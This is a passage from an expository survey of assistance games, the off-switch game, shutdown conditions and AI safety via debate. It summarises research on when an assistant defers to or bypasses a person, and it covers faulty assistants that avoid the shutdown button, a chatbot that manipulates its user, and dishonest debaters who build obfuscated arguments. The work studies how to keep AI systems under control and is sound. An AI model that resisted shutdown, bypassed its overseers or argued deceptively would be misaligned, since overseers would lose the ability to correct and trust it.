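Randomising does not help, because the two players randomise separately. With five or more preferences and one fewer signal than preferences, the pair does not reach even the 63% benchmark.

An assistant that recommends music or news may well change what its user wants later, but the main theorems assume that it doesn't. The counterexample requires preferences that always move to wherever communication is weakest. The proof does not show that learning fails when people's tastes respond to an assistant in milder ways.

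### The person's half of the algorithm

The person in these theorems has to follow a prescribed algorithm too. The algorithm maintains a probability distribution over blended policies, with one number for every combination of a human action and a response, and updates it after each round using the rewards that all the other combinations would have earned. Occasionally it draws a new blend and rounds it to a definite policy. The assistant's part is much simpler, since it needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives. It can use any method that tracks changes well enough.

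A designer would want the reverse, since designers can program the assistant but not its users. If the person does something else, the assistant can still learn good responses to that person's habits. But the two may settle on a poor convention, like the players who keep choosing B when both would earn more from A. The theorems fit better where software plays both parts, such as when developers train an assistant against a simulated user.

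### Games that one round can solve

Interface designers usually simplify the problem before trying to solve it. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) models an interface as a game in which the user and the assistant each see part of the situation and may have different rewards. Solving such games is generally infeasible, but assuming that one player's policy is known reduces the game to a single-agent problem. A designer can then compute an assistant for a known user policy, or a researcher can predict how users will adapt to an existing assistant, such as an autocorrect system. One example is a pointing aid that infers the user's likely target from cursor movements, on the assumption that users move towards the target except for occasional mistakes.

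Another approach is to look for games that are already easy to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class in which the assistant can learn the person's goal from a single action, without any loss on the task. In its example, a robot helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person and then the robot each add one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

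Suppose the robot initially assigns a 20% probability to the person wanting the wide shape. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone. Under this assumption, someone who wants the wide shape always starts at the side, while someone who wants the tall one starts there half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot raises the probability of the wide shape only to one-third, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one-third, no matter how rational the robot assumes the person is.

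Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by reasoning one step further. A person who wants the tall shape and knows how this robot works would rather start on top, because a block at the side leaves the robot less certain and so more likely to make a mistake. If the robot chooses noisily with β = 1, this person can expect 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. A person who wants the wide shape still does better at the side. A second, *pragmatic* robot that expects people to reason like this can treat a block at the side as a clear sign that the person wants the wide shape, so both kinds of people get the full 2 points.

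Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if this reasoning gives every goal at least one action that no other goal shares, and if using those actions never lowers the achievable reward. In such a game, the pair is jointly optimal because it earns as much as it would if the robot had known the goal all along, and no policies can earn more than that. Once the planner has computed the values for a robot that knows the goal, the remaining work grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With 5 of each, that is 125 combinations.

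This is consistent with the 63% ceiling. Action-separable games need at least as many human actions as goals, whereas the coverage problem is hard because there are only a few signals for many preferences. Even the three options in the paperclip game are too few to identify every value of θ.

The result also depends on the person reasoning in the expected way. The table gives the average score in the block example when 20% of people want the wide shape.

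| | Person acts as if alone | Person anticipates the ordinary robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary robot** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Pragmatic robot** | 1.2 | 2.0 |

When people act as if alone, the pragmatic robot does worse, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and the robot misreads them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised similar concerns, but reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, so a person always has some action that leads to the result they want. They call this property corrigibility.

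The proof assumes a perfectly rational person. Under the assumptions above, someone who wants the tall shape starts on top 95% of the time if their own β is about 7. If they think the ordinary robot is nearly perfect (β = 10), a block at the side is hardly riskier than one on top, and their own β would have to be about 1,160 for them to start on top as often. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on the block example by calculation, without human participants.

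### A game with 10^400 goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on a much larger game, without trying to prove that it plays optimally. A person and an assistant build a house in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The game has ten block types, over 20,000 possible actions and about 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

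Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a model of the person's behaviour and then look for the assistant's best response to it. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to find it. Most of the assistant's guesses about the house early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

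Their own method separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and the aim of the game. An assistant knows neither the plan of the house nor the person's next move, so AssistanceZero's network has four outputs:

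- how promising each of the assistant's actions is;
- how much reward to expect from the current position;
- which type of block the plan probably has at each location;
- what the person will probably do next.

The search uses the last two to simulate the consequences of each action, and training then moves the network's choices towards those the search favoured. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. The best PPO version built 7%. AssistanceZero did as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

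The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. Two of the models were trained only to maximise reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human. Both predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, completing at most 18% in that time. The most realistic models combined imitation with planning. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with other human models, which is direct evidence that a best response to an unrealistic human model can be a poor assistant.

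Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others that they trained more like current language models. One predicted what a person would do next, like a code-completion tool. The other also learned to imitate an expert human helper. A planning-based model simulated the person in these tests.

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Person's placements and removals | Share of house completed |
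|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Predicts the person | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

The comparison does not include full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues thought it was difficult to apply because a single step, such as moving left, is hard to judge on its own.

They also ran a study with 16 human participants. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three helpers in varying order. Participants rated the helpers on a five-point scale of helpfulness, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, after a person removed one or two wrong blocks,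 it removed the other wrong ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user, since the conversation is judged against the real task. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training of this kind for open-ended chat. A language model extracts users' goals from real conversations, and a simulated user receives one of them, while the assistant sees only the messages. Because every training conversation is with a simulated user, an assistant may learn responses that suit the simulator better than they suit real people.

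## The off-switch game: when an optimal assistant lets itself be turned off

People want to be able to turn off an AI system that is about to do harm, but a capable system might resist because almost any goal is easier to reach while it is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others have replied that a machine would resist only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this dispute as a very small assistance game. It proves that an assistant does best by not disabling its off switch if it is unsure what the person wants and can count on the person to judge correctly.

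An assistant *defers* if it lets the person decide and then complies. It behaves *optimally* if no other behaviour has a higher expected payoff. Under the theorem's assumptions, deferring is always optimal, but later research has found many cases in which it is not.

### Act, wait or switch off

The assistant is considering one action, such as booking a flight. The action is worth U to the person, and both players receive the person's payoff. The person knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution for it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

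- It can act at once, which yields U. This option covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The assistant's incentive to wait is

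Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected payoff from waiting. The second is the best expected payoff the assistant can get without the person, by acting if the action looks good on average and switching itself off if it looks bad. If Δ is positive, waiting is the only optimal choice. If Δ is zero, waiting ties with another choice. If Δ is negative, an optimal assistant does not wait.

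A rational person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Whatever the value of U, waiting yields at least as much as acting or switching off. The same holds on average, so Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad, because waiting yields more than acting if the action is bad and more than switching off if it is good.

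Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| Assistant's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait for a rational person | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here Δ is 4, the expected harm that the person prevents (a loss of 20 with probability 0.2). The assistant defers even though it thinks the action is probably good and would go ahead if it couldn't ask.

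A more confident assistant has less to gain from deferring. If the probability of harm were one in a thousand, acting would yield 9.97 and deferring 9.99, so deferring would still be optimal, but only by 0.02. If the assistant is certain the action is good, the two choices yield the same payoff, so both are optimal under the theorem and the assistant has no reason to prefer deferring.

### The case for an unsure assistant

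AI researchers usually treat an agent's reward function as known. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is often harmless, because an agent that can never learn more about its reward behaves as if its reward function were the average of all the possible ones. In the example, such an agent would treat the action as worth 4 and go ahead. An off switch changes this, because a person who presses it for a reason reveals something about U.

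Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how much depends on that reason by comparing the person with a random event such as a lightning strike. Suppose the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever it is worth. In the example, waiting then yields 4p, which is never more than the 4 from acting. In general, a random mixture of acting and switching off cannot beat the better of the two. Soares and colleagues (2015) had tried to change an agent's reward function so that it would accept a shutdown, but at best they made it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, uncertainty about what the person wants gives the assistant a reason to keep the switch working, and with a rational person it never does better by switching itself off than by waiting.

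This is the argument for building AI systems that treat their own objectives as uncertain and human behaviour as evidence about them. But too much uncertainty makes an assistant less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer whose customers have different preferences, and an assistant that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The average payoff was highest when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. An assistant that gave the signal too little weight had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from, because an assistant that knows little about what the person wants also knows little about what to propose, and can be nearly useless even if it always defers.

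The person's decision is also the assistant's only source of information about U in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the assistant could learn about U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

The theorem closely resembles a result in decision theory that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why AI systems might not defer despite this result. First, a system might not value learning, since the result covers agents that maximise expected payoff and update by Bayes' rule, and can fail for agents that decide differently. Second, a system that does value learning might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer.

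### People who press the wrong button

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

This exceeds 4, the value of acting, only if ε is below 1/3. If the person errs 40% of the time, waiting yields 3.2, so an assistant that defers leaves the person worse off than one that bypasses them. The threshold also depends on how confident the assistant is. If it puts the probability of harm at one in a thousand, an error rate of just over 0.2% makes bypassing the person optimal.

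Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler would have little idea when to stop the car, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

Which kind of error the person makes also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that the optimal choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good, its average worth if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. In the example, if the person blocks a good action with probability b and allows a bad one with probability c, waiting yields 8 − 8b − 4c.

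A person who approves everything has b = 0 and c = 1, so waiting yields 4, the same as acting, and the assistant has no reason to bypass them. But if the person never allows a bad action and blocks more than half of the good ones, bypassing them is optimal. When the assistant expects an action to do good on balance, excessive caution, but not rubber-stamping, can therefore give it a reason to avoid oversight. If it expected the action to do harm on balance, it would do better to switch itself off than to ask someone who approves everything.

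A noisily rational human with β = 0.1 blocks the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring to this human yields about 5.4 on average, so it is still optimal. It stops being optimal when β falls below about 0.053, where the human blocks the good action 37% of the time and allows the bad one 26% of the time.

If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

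Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the person overrules the assistant's best guess, and π′ measures how steeply the person's approval rises as the action gets better. The first term is the benefit from the link between the person's decisions and U. The second is the assistant's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. If approval does not rise with U on average, there is no such benefit, so Δ cannot be positive.

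The two-outcome example has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. For a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, Δ is about 3.05 when the person is rational. If further evidence reduces the standard deviation to 4 while the mean stays the same, Δ falls to 0.33, and at a standard deviation of 2 it is 0.017. As the assistant learns more, less human error is enough to make deferring a mistake.

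In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg and colleagues model a person who errs as someone who prefers the worse outcome, and that the assistant in that model learns nothing about the person's preferences. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person first sends the assistant a set of preferences, such as choices between risottos with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method, to estimate the person's taste and the uncertainty of that estimate. When it considers a new recipe, it can use it, keep the familiar one or let the person decide. The person compares the recipes with some random noise, so they are most likely to choose wrongly when the two are nearly equal.

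The table shows when it is optimal for the assistant to defer.

| | Assistant certain of the person's taste | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational person** | Ties with the best alternative | Always optimal |
| **Error-prone person** | Never optimal | Depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

Uncertainty is thus necessary but not sufficient for an assistant to defer to an error-prone person. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant received 30 noisy preferences and used one of four methods to estimate the person's taste. One method kept only the most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. The other three kept a measure of uncertainty and made broadly similar decisions.

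Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems built without a measure of uncertainty may disable their own off switches. They count every failure to defer as disabling the switch, assuming that the assistant proposes new recipes that improve on the old one whenever it can. But an assistant that keeps the familiar recipe also fails to defer, and it does nothing to prevent the person from switching it off.

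### When asking has a price

In the original game, asking the person does not lower the payoff. If asking lowers it by c in the example and the person never errs, waiting yields 8 − c, so deferring stops being optimal when c exceeds 4. If the person errs with probability ε, waiting beats acting only if 12ε + c is below 4. With a 10% error rate, the assistant should ask only if c is below 2.8. An assistant that is certain what the person wants gains nothing by asking, so it should never defer if asking lowers the payoff at all, however rational the person is.

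Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. The robot would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. The optimal robot asks when it has real doubts and otherwise keeps working. By the standard of the off-switch game, it fails to defer every time it acts without asking. An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including shutdown, and Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Gleave would prefer the robot that asks only when unsure, provided its confidence is well founded.

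*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies how and when to use limited human oversight in a setting where the assistant does not have to infer what the person wants.

A second simplification is that the original game lasts only one round. Suppose a second action with the same odds follows the first, and the person can answer only "go ahead" or "switch off". If the person answers "switch off" to the first proposal, the assistant learns that this action is bad. But shutting down yields 0, while dropping the action and asking about the next one yields 8. The optimal assistant therefore accepts the person's judgement about the action but stays on, disobeying the instruction to shut down.

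Freedman and Gleave repair this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which tells the assistant to drop the current action but stay on. A rational person would then choose "switch off" only if nothing else the assistant could do was worth doing, so obeying is optimal again. However, people find long plans hard to judge, and the more mistakes they make, the more often the assistant does better by ignoring them. Breaking the plan into small steps makes it easier to judge but requires more questions, which brings back the drawback of asking. Freedman and Gleave note that the assistants in their examples usually fail fairly safely, by pausing or seeking more information instead of carrying out the rejected action.

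*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command and the person's preferences as separate messages from the person to the assistant. The assistant can act to block or cause its own shutdown. A satisfactory assistant must shut down safely on command, neither prevent nor provoke the command, and otherwise do its job well. An assistant that maximizes only expected payoff will obey the command when obeying gives it the highest expected payoff.

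### When the assistant knows something that the person doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows everything relevant about the action. That assumption is least realistic for the systems people most want to be able to switch off, because those systems may have far more information than their users. In the version by Garber and colleagues, each player sees only part of the situation. The person is still perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty and both players receive the same payoff, but an optimal assistant sometimes decides without asking the person.

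Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants to delete some files, and only they know whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has some code for the job, and only the assistant can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it yields 0.

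| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. The person does not know which kind of code the assistant has. On version 1.0, they expect an average payoff of −1 from running it, so they refuse. On version 2.0, they expect +2, so they agree. The expected payoff for the pair is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Those answers are right for modern code, but with legacy code the person would refuse a gain of 3 and accept a loss of 1. Running legacy code without asking secures the gain but still incurs the loss. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. If the assistant could tell the person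 which kind of code it had, it could defer every time and the expected payoff would be 2.

The original theorem holds in a more general form. If the assistant has no useful information that the person lacks, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers, even if the person does not know everything. If the person has no useful information that the assistant lacks, there is an optimal pair in which it never defers. Garber and colleagues found a counterexample showing that giving the person more information does not always make the assistant defer more.

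A variant of the game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B. Again, only the assistant can see the type of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first the person can see only the first digit of the version number, so they cannot tell 1.0 from 1.1. The pair does best when the assistant always asks and the person agrees only on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, they can answer perfectly for code B by refusing on 1.0 and agreeing on 1.1 and 2.0. With code A, the same answers would miss a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and accept a loss of 2 on 1.1. The optimal assistant therefore runs code A without asking and asks only with code B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, although the assistant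 now asks only half the time.

For a given version, the person has to give the same answer whichever type of code the assistant has, unless the assistant's decision to ask reveals something about the type. With the new information, the pair does best if the assistant asks about one type of code and bypasses the person on the other. If the assistant always had to wait for an answer, the expected payoff would be 7/6, which is still higher than without the information. Bypassing the person adds another 1/6.

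Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send the person a limited message. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the optimal assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. If the assistant can communicate everything it has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant in which the assistant always defers.

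Garber and colleagues also study people who infer nothing from the assistant's decision to ask them. The assistant may still defer less to such a person when that person knows more. Extra information can even lower the pair's payoff, which cannot happen when both players follow an optimal plan.

Even when an assistant's policy maximises a person's payoff, the person may have reason to object to being bypassed, because, as Garber and colleagues argue, a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. An assistant that avoids shutdown to earn 7/4 instead of 1 chooses the higher payoff in the model, but the model's payoffs may be wrong.

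### When the assistant's model is wrong

The assistant calculates Δ from its own beliefs. Suppose that in the original example it is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10, and knows that the person errs 1% of the time. It calculates that waiting yields 9.9 and acting yields 10, so it acts. In reality, waiting would yield 7.88 and acting yields 4. The assistant is optimal according to its beliefs, but because those beliefs are wrong, the person loses almost half the value that waiting would have yielded.

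*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a case in which nothing the person does can make up for an error in the assistant's reward function. The assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one, and the person recommends one of them. The risky action is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. Nine in ten assistants have the right reward function. The rest have a sign error that makes them value the risky action at 54 when θ is 1. They always choose it, whatever the person recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1.

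In 5% of cases the assistant has the error and θ is 1, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, because no action is worth more than 2. The average is therefore negative whatever policy the person follows.

Giving the person a shutdown command does not help if the assistant decides whether to obey it. A faulty assistant calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it continues. If the programmers instead hard-code the assistant to shut down on command, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant starts on the risky one. Working assistants then score 1 and faulty ones score 0, for an average of 0.9.

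Hard-coding works only if the assistant cannot avoid the situation in which the person can give the command. If there is another route to the risky outcome, a faulty assistant takes it, and the average is negative again. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. One is to give the assistant a large reward for shutting down, but then the working assistants shut down as well and the average is zero. The other is to give it a reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing once it reached the button. This works if avoiding the button reduces the assistant's expected reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, for example because the assistant can use the button's hardware for something else.

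The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the assistant's posterior is correct. A faulty assistant could learn θ perfectly and still get the sign wrong. A related worry, the problem of fully updated deference, is that an assistant that has learned all it can will have no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer. Gleave's example is an AI system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the system may attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes. Gleave notes that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never believed their theorem solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

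Testing the assistant's model first may not catch the error. Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an assistant should obey for a trial period and keep obeying afterward if its model predicts the person's choices poorly. Carey imagines an assistant that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the person repeatedly chooses the good one, the assistant's predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and then takes the bad action every time. Carey concludes that the shutdown command should run through a small module that programmers can verify separately, and that the assistant should have no incentive to remove or damage the module even when the rest of its program contains serious errors.

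### Conditions for control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what kind of behaviour guarantees that the person ends up no worse off than a neutral level, set at 0. They do not ask when an optimal assistant would defer. Their assistant makes one decision before the person gives an instruction and another afterwards, so the model covers assistants that influence the instruction itself, such as a chatbot that manipulates a user into continuing a conversation. They also distinguish the decision to shut down from an actual shutdown, because an assistant might already have started other programs that keep running.

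They prove that three conditions together are sufficient:

- *Obedience*: the assistant and any programs it has started shut down whenever the person asks, even in situations where the person would not normally have asked.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- *Caution*: shutting down would do no harm on average. This rules out an assistant that makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

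The proof divides situations into two kinds. When stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient assistant complies. In all other situations, the result is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore at least as good as under a permanent shutdown, and caution ensures that the average under a permanent shutdown is not negative.

None of this requires the assistant to be optimal. In the example with +10 and −20, a vigilant person never allows the bad action but may block the good one as often as they like. If they block it 75% of the time, an obedient assistant yields 2 on average, while bypassing the person would yield 4, so the optimal assistant of the off-switch game would act without asking. The obedient assistant meets all three conditions despite its lower payoff, and its guarantee holds even if its beliefs about U are wrong.

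Carey and Everitt also show why obeying can be better than doing what the person wants without being told. In their example, a chatbot could manipulate a user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite, so that it stops exactly when the user would be better off. The user would be worse off, however, if they had simply wanted the chatbot to do as they said. An assistant passes a stricter test if the person would never be worse off than with the assistant shut down, even if their wishes and instructions had been different. Carey and Everitt prove that this test requires exactly obedience from the assistant and vigilance from the person, as long as the change in the person's wishes does not make them less vigilant.

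An assistant in an assistance game does not automatically meet these conditions. Carey and Everitt prove that it will shut down when it needs to if it can work out the person's values from what it has observed, it controls its own shutdown, the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and it knows everything the person's instruction was based on. They say such results hold only in restricted circumstances. Carey's faulty assistants cannot work out the person's values, and the assistant in the File Deletion Game does not know everything the instruction was based on, because it cannot see which version the person has.

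Carey and Everitt propose having the assistant maximise its reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person. A programmer who could write that down could build an assistant to pursue it directly, and would need a shutdown command much less. Carey and Everitt suggest that other methods might come close enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan before the person approves it, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. They don't claim that any of these can guarantee that a person is vigilant, as the theorem requires. Shutdown itself can also be hard to define, for example when an AI system is running an electricity network.

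*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference into the assistant's objective. The assistant has five scores, for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and task performance. Deference ranks first, and the weights are set far enough apart that no gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Nayebi proves that such an assistant is corrigible in the single-round game with partial information, and extends the guarantee to many rounds and to scores learned with some error. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always waits yields 1 instead of 7/4, unless it can tell the person which kind of code it has.

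## Debate: two AI systems argue before a limited human judge

A shutdown command protects people only if they can tell when to use it, and an AI system may propose a plan that nobody can assess without help. In *debate*, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer, and a person judges between them. If this works, people could supervise AI systems on questions they can't answer or even check themselves.

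*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a person who reads the exchange decides which system said the most useful true things. Developers would train the systems by having them debate each other many times, as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. After training, a user can take an answer without running a debate.

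The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both systems should do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter that depends on the people and the task. Theorists have since tried to find debate rules and kinds of question for which an honest debater provably wins.

### One path through a tree too large to read

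Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists every relevant fact about beaches, prices and weather. All the possible statements and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the end of that path shows who would win the whole argument.

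Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time. If H answers the question alone, it can solve only problems in P. If Alice may supply something for H to check, it can solve problems in NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins when there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H accepts, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every".

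If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a textbook result shows that formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning choice at each of her turns, whatever Bob has said, and if it is false, Bob has a winning choice at each of his, whatever Alice has said. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both sides play optimally.

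Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice says that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She must also say how many are in each half. She claims 4 from 1 to 8, which is right, and 3 from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second claim. Alice splits it into 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the false claim. Two more splits leave her claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that it isn't. If Alice had started with the correct total, she could have given correct counts at every split, and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

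The judge only adds a few pairs of numbers and tests one number. A debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 bits would take about 1,000 splits, even though no computer could check the numbers one by one.

### How many bits the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to look at, because a debate of 1,000 rounds is still a lot to read.

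In *cross-examination*, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer to that step, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. For m steps, the pointer takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. For a computation of a million steps, that is 23 bits.

The trick also works on the judge's own reasoning. If a debate ends with a long check by the judge, Alice can write out that check too, and Bob can point to an error in it. For any problem that debate can solve, the judge can then decide the answer by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The converse also holds if the judge may have some fixed advice for each input length.

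No judge can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, has at most 2^k possible places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say "around 20" bits are enough for such an input, but the number depends on the length of the final check. If the check takes as many steps as the square of the input's length, their formula gives 43. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most a few bits.

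These results measure how much the judge reads, but Alice may have to write far more. Like the original theorem, they also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Bob won because he knew which half was wrong.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics questions in which people played all the parts. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and most of them had a remedy. Debaters who gave evasive answers had to state definite claims. To stop an AI debater from changing the meaning of its words during the debate, its opponent could question a saved copy of it that did not know how the debate had continued. But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that must contain an error,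 but neither side can find it.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, has prime factors. The honest debater can show that it does with a quick test. The dishonest one replies that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a feasible time. The same problem recurs each time the debaters split a range further. A judge who follows any one path through the splits will almost always end at a true statement.

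Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge might notice that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To construct such an argument, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer. After ten such steps, a debater with a wrong answer has probably relied on several false statements without knowing which ones are false.

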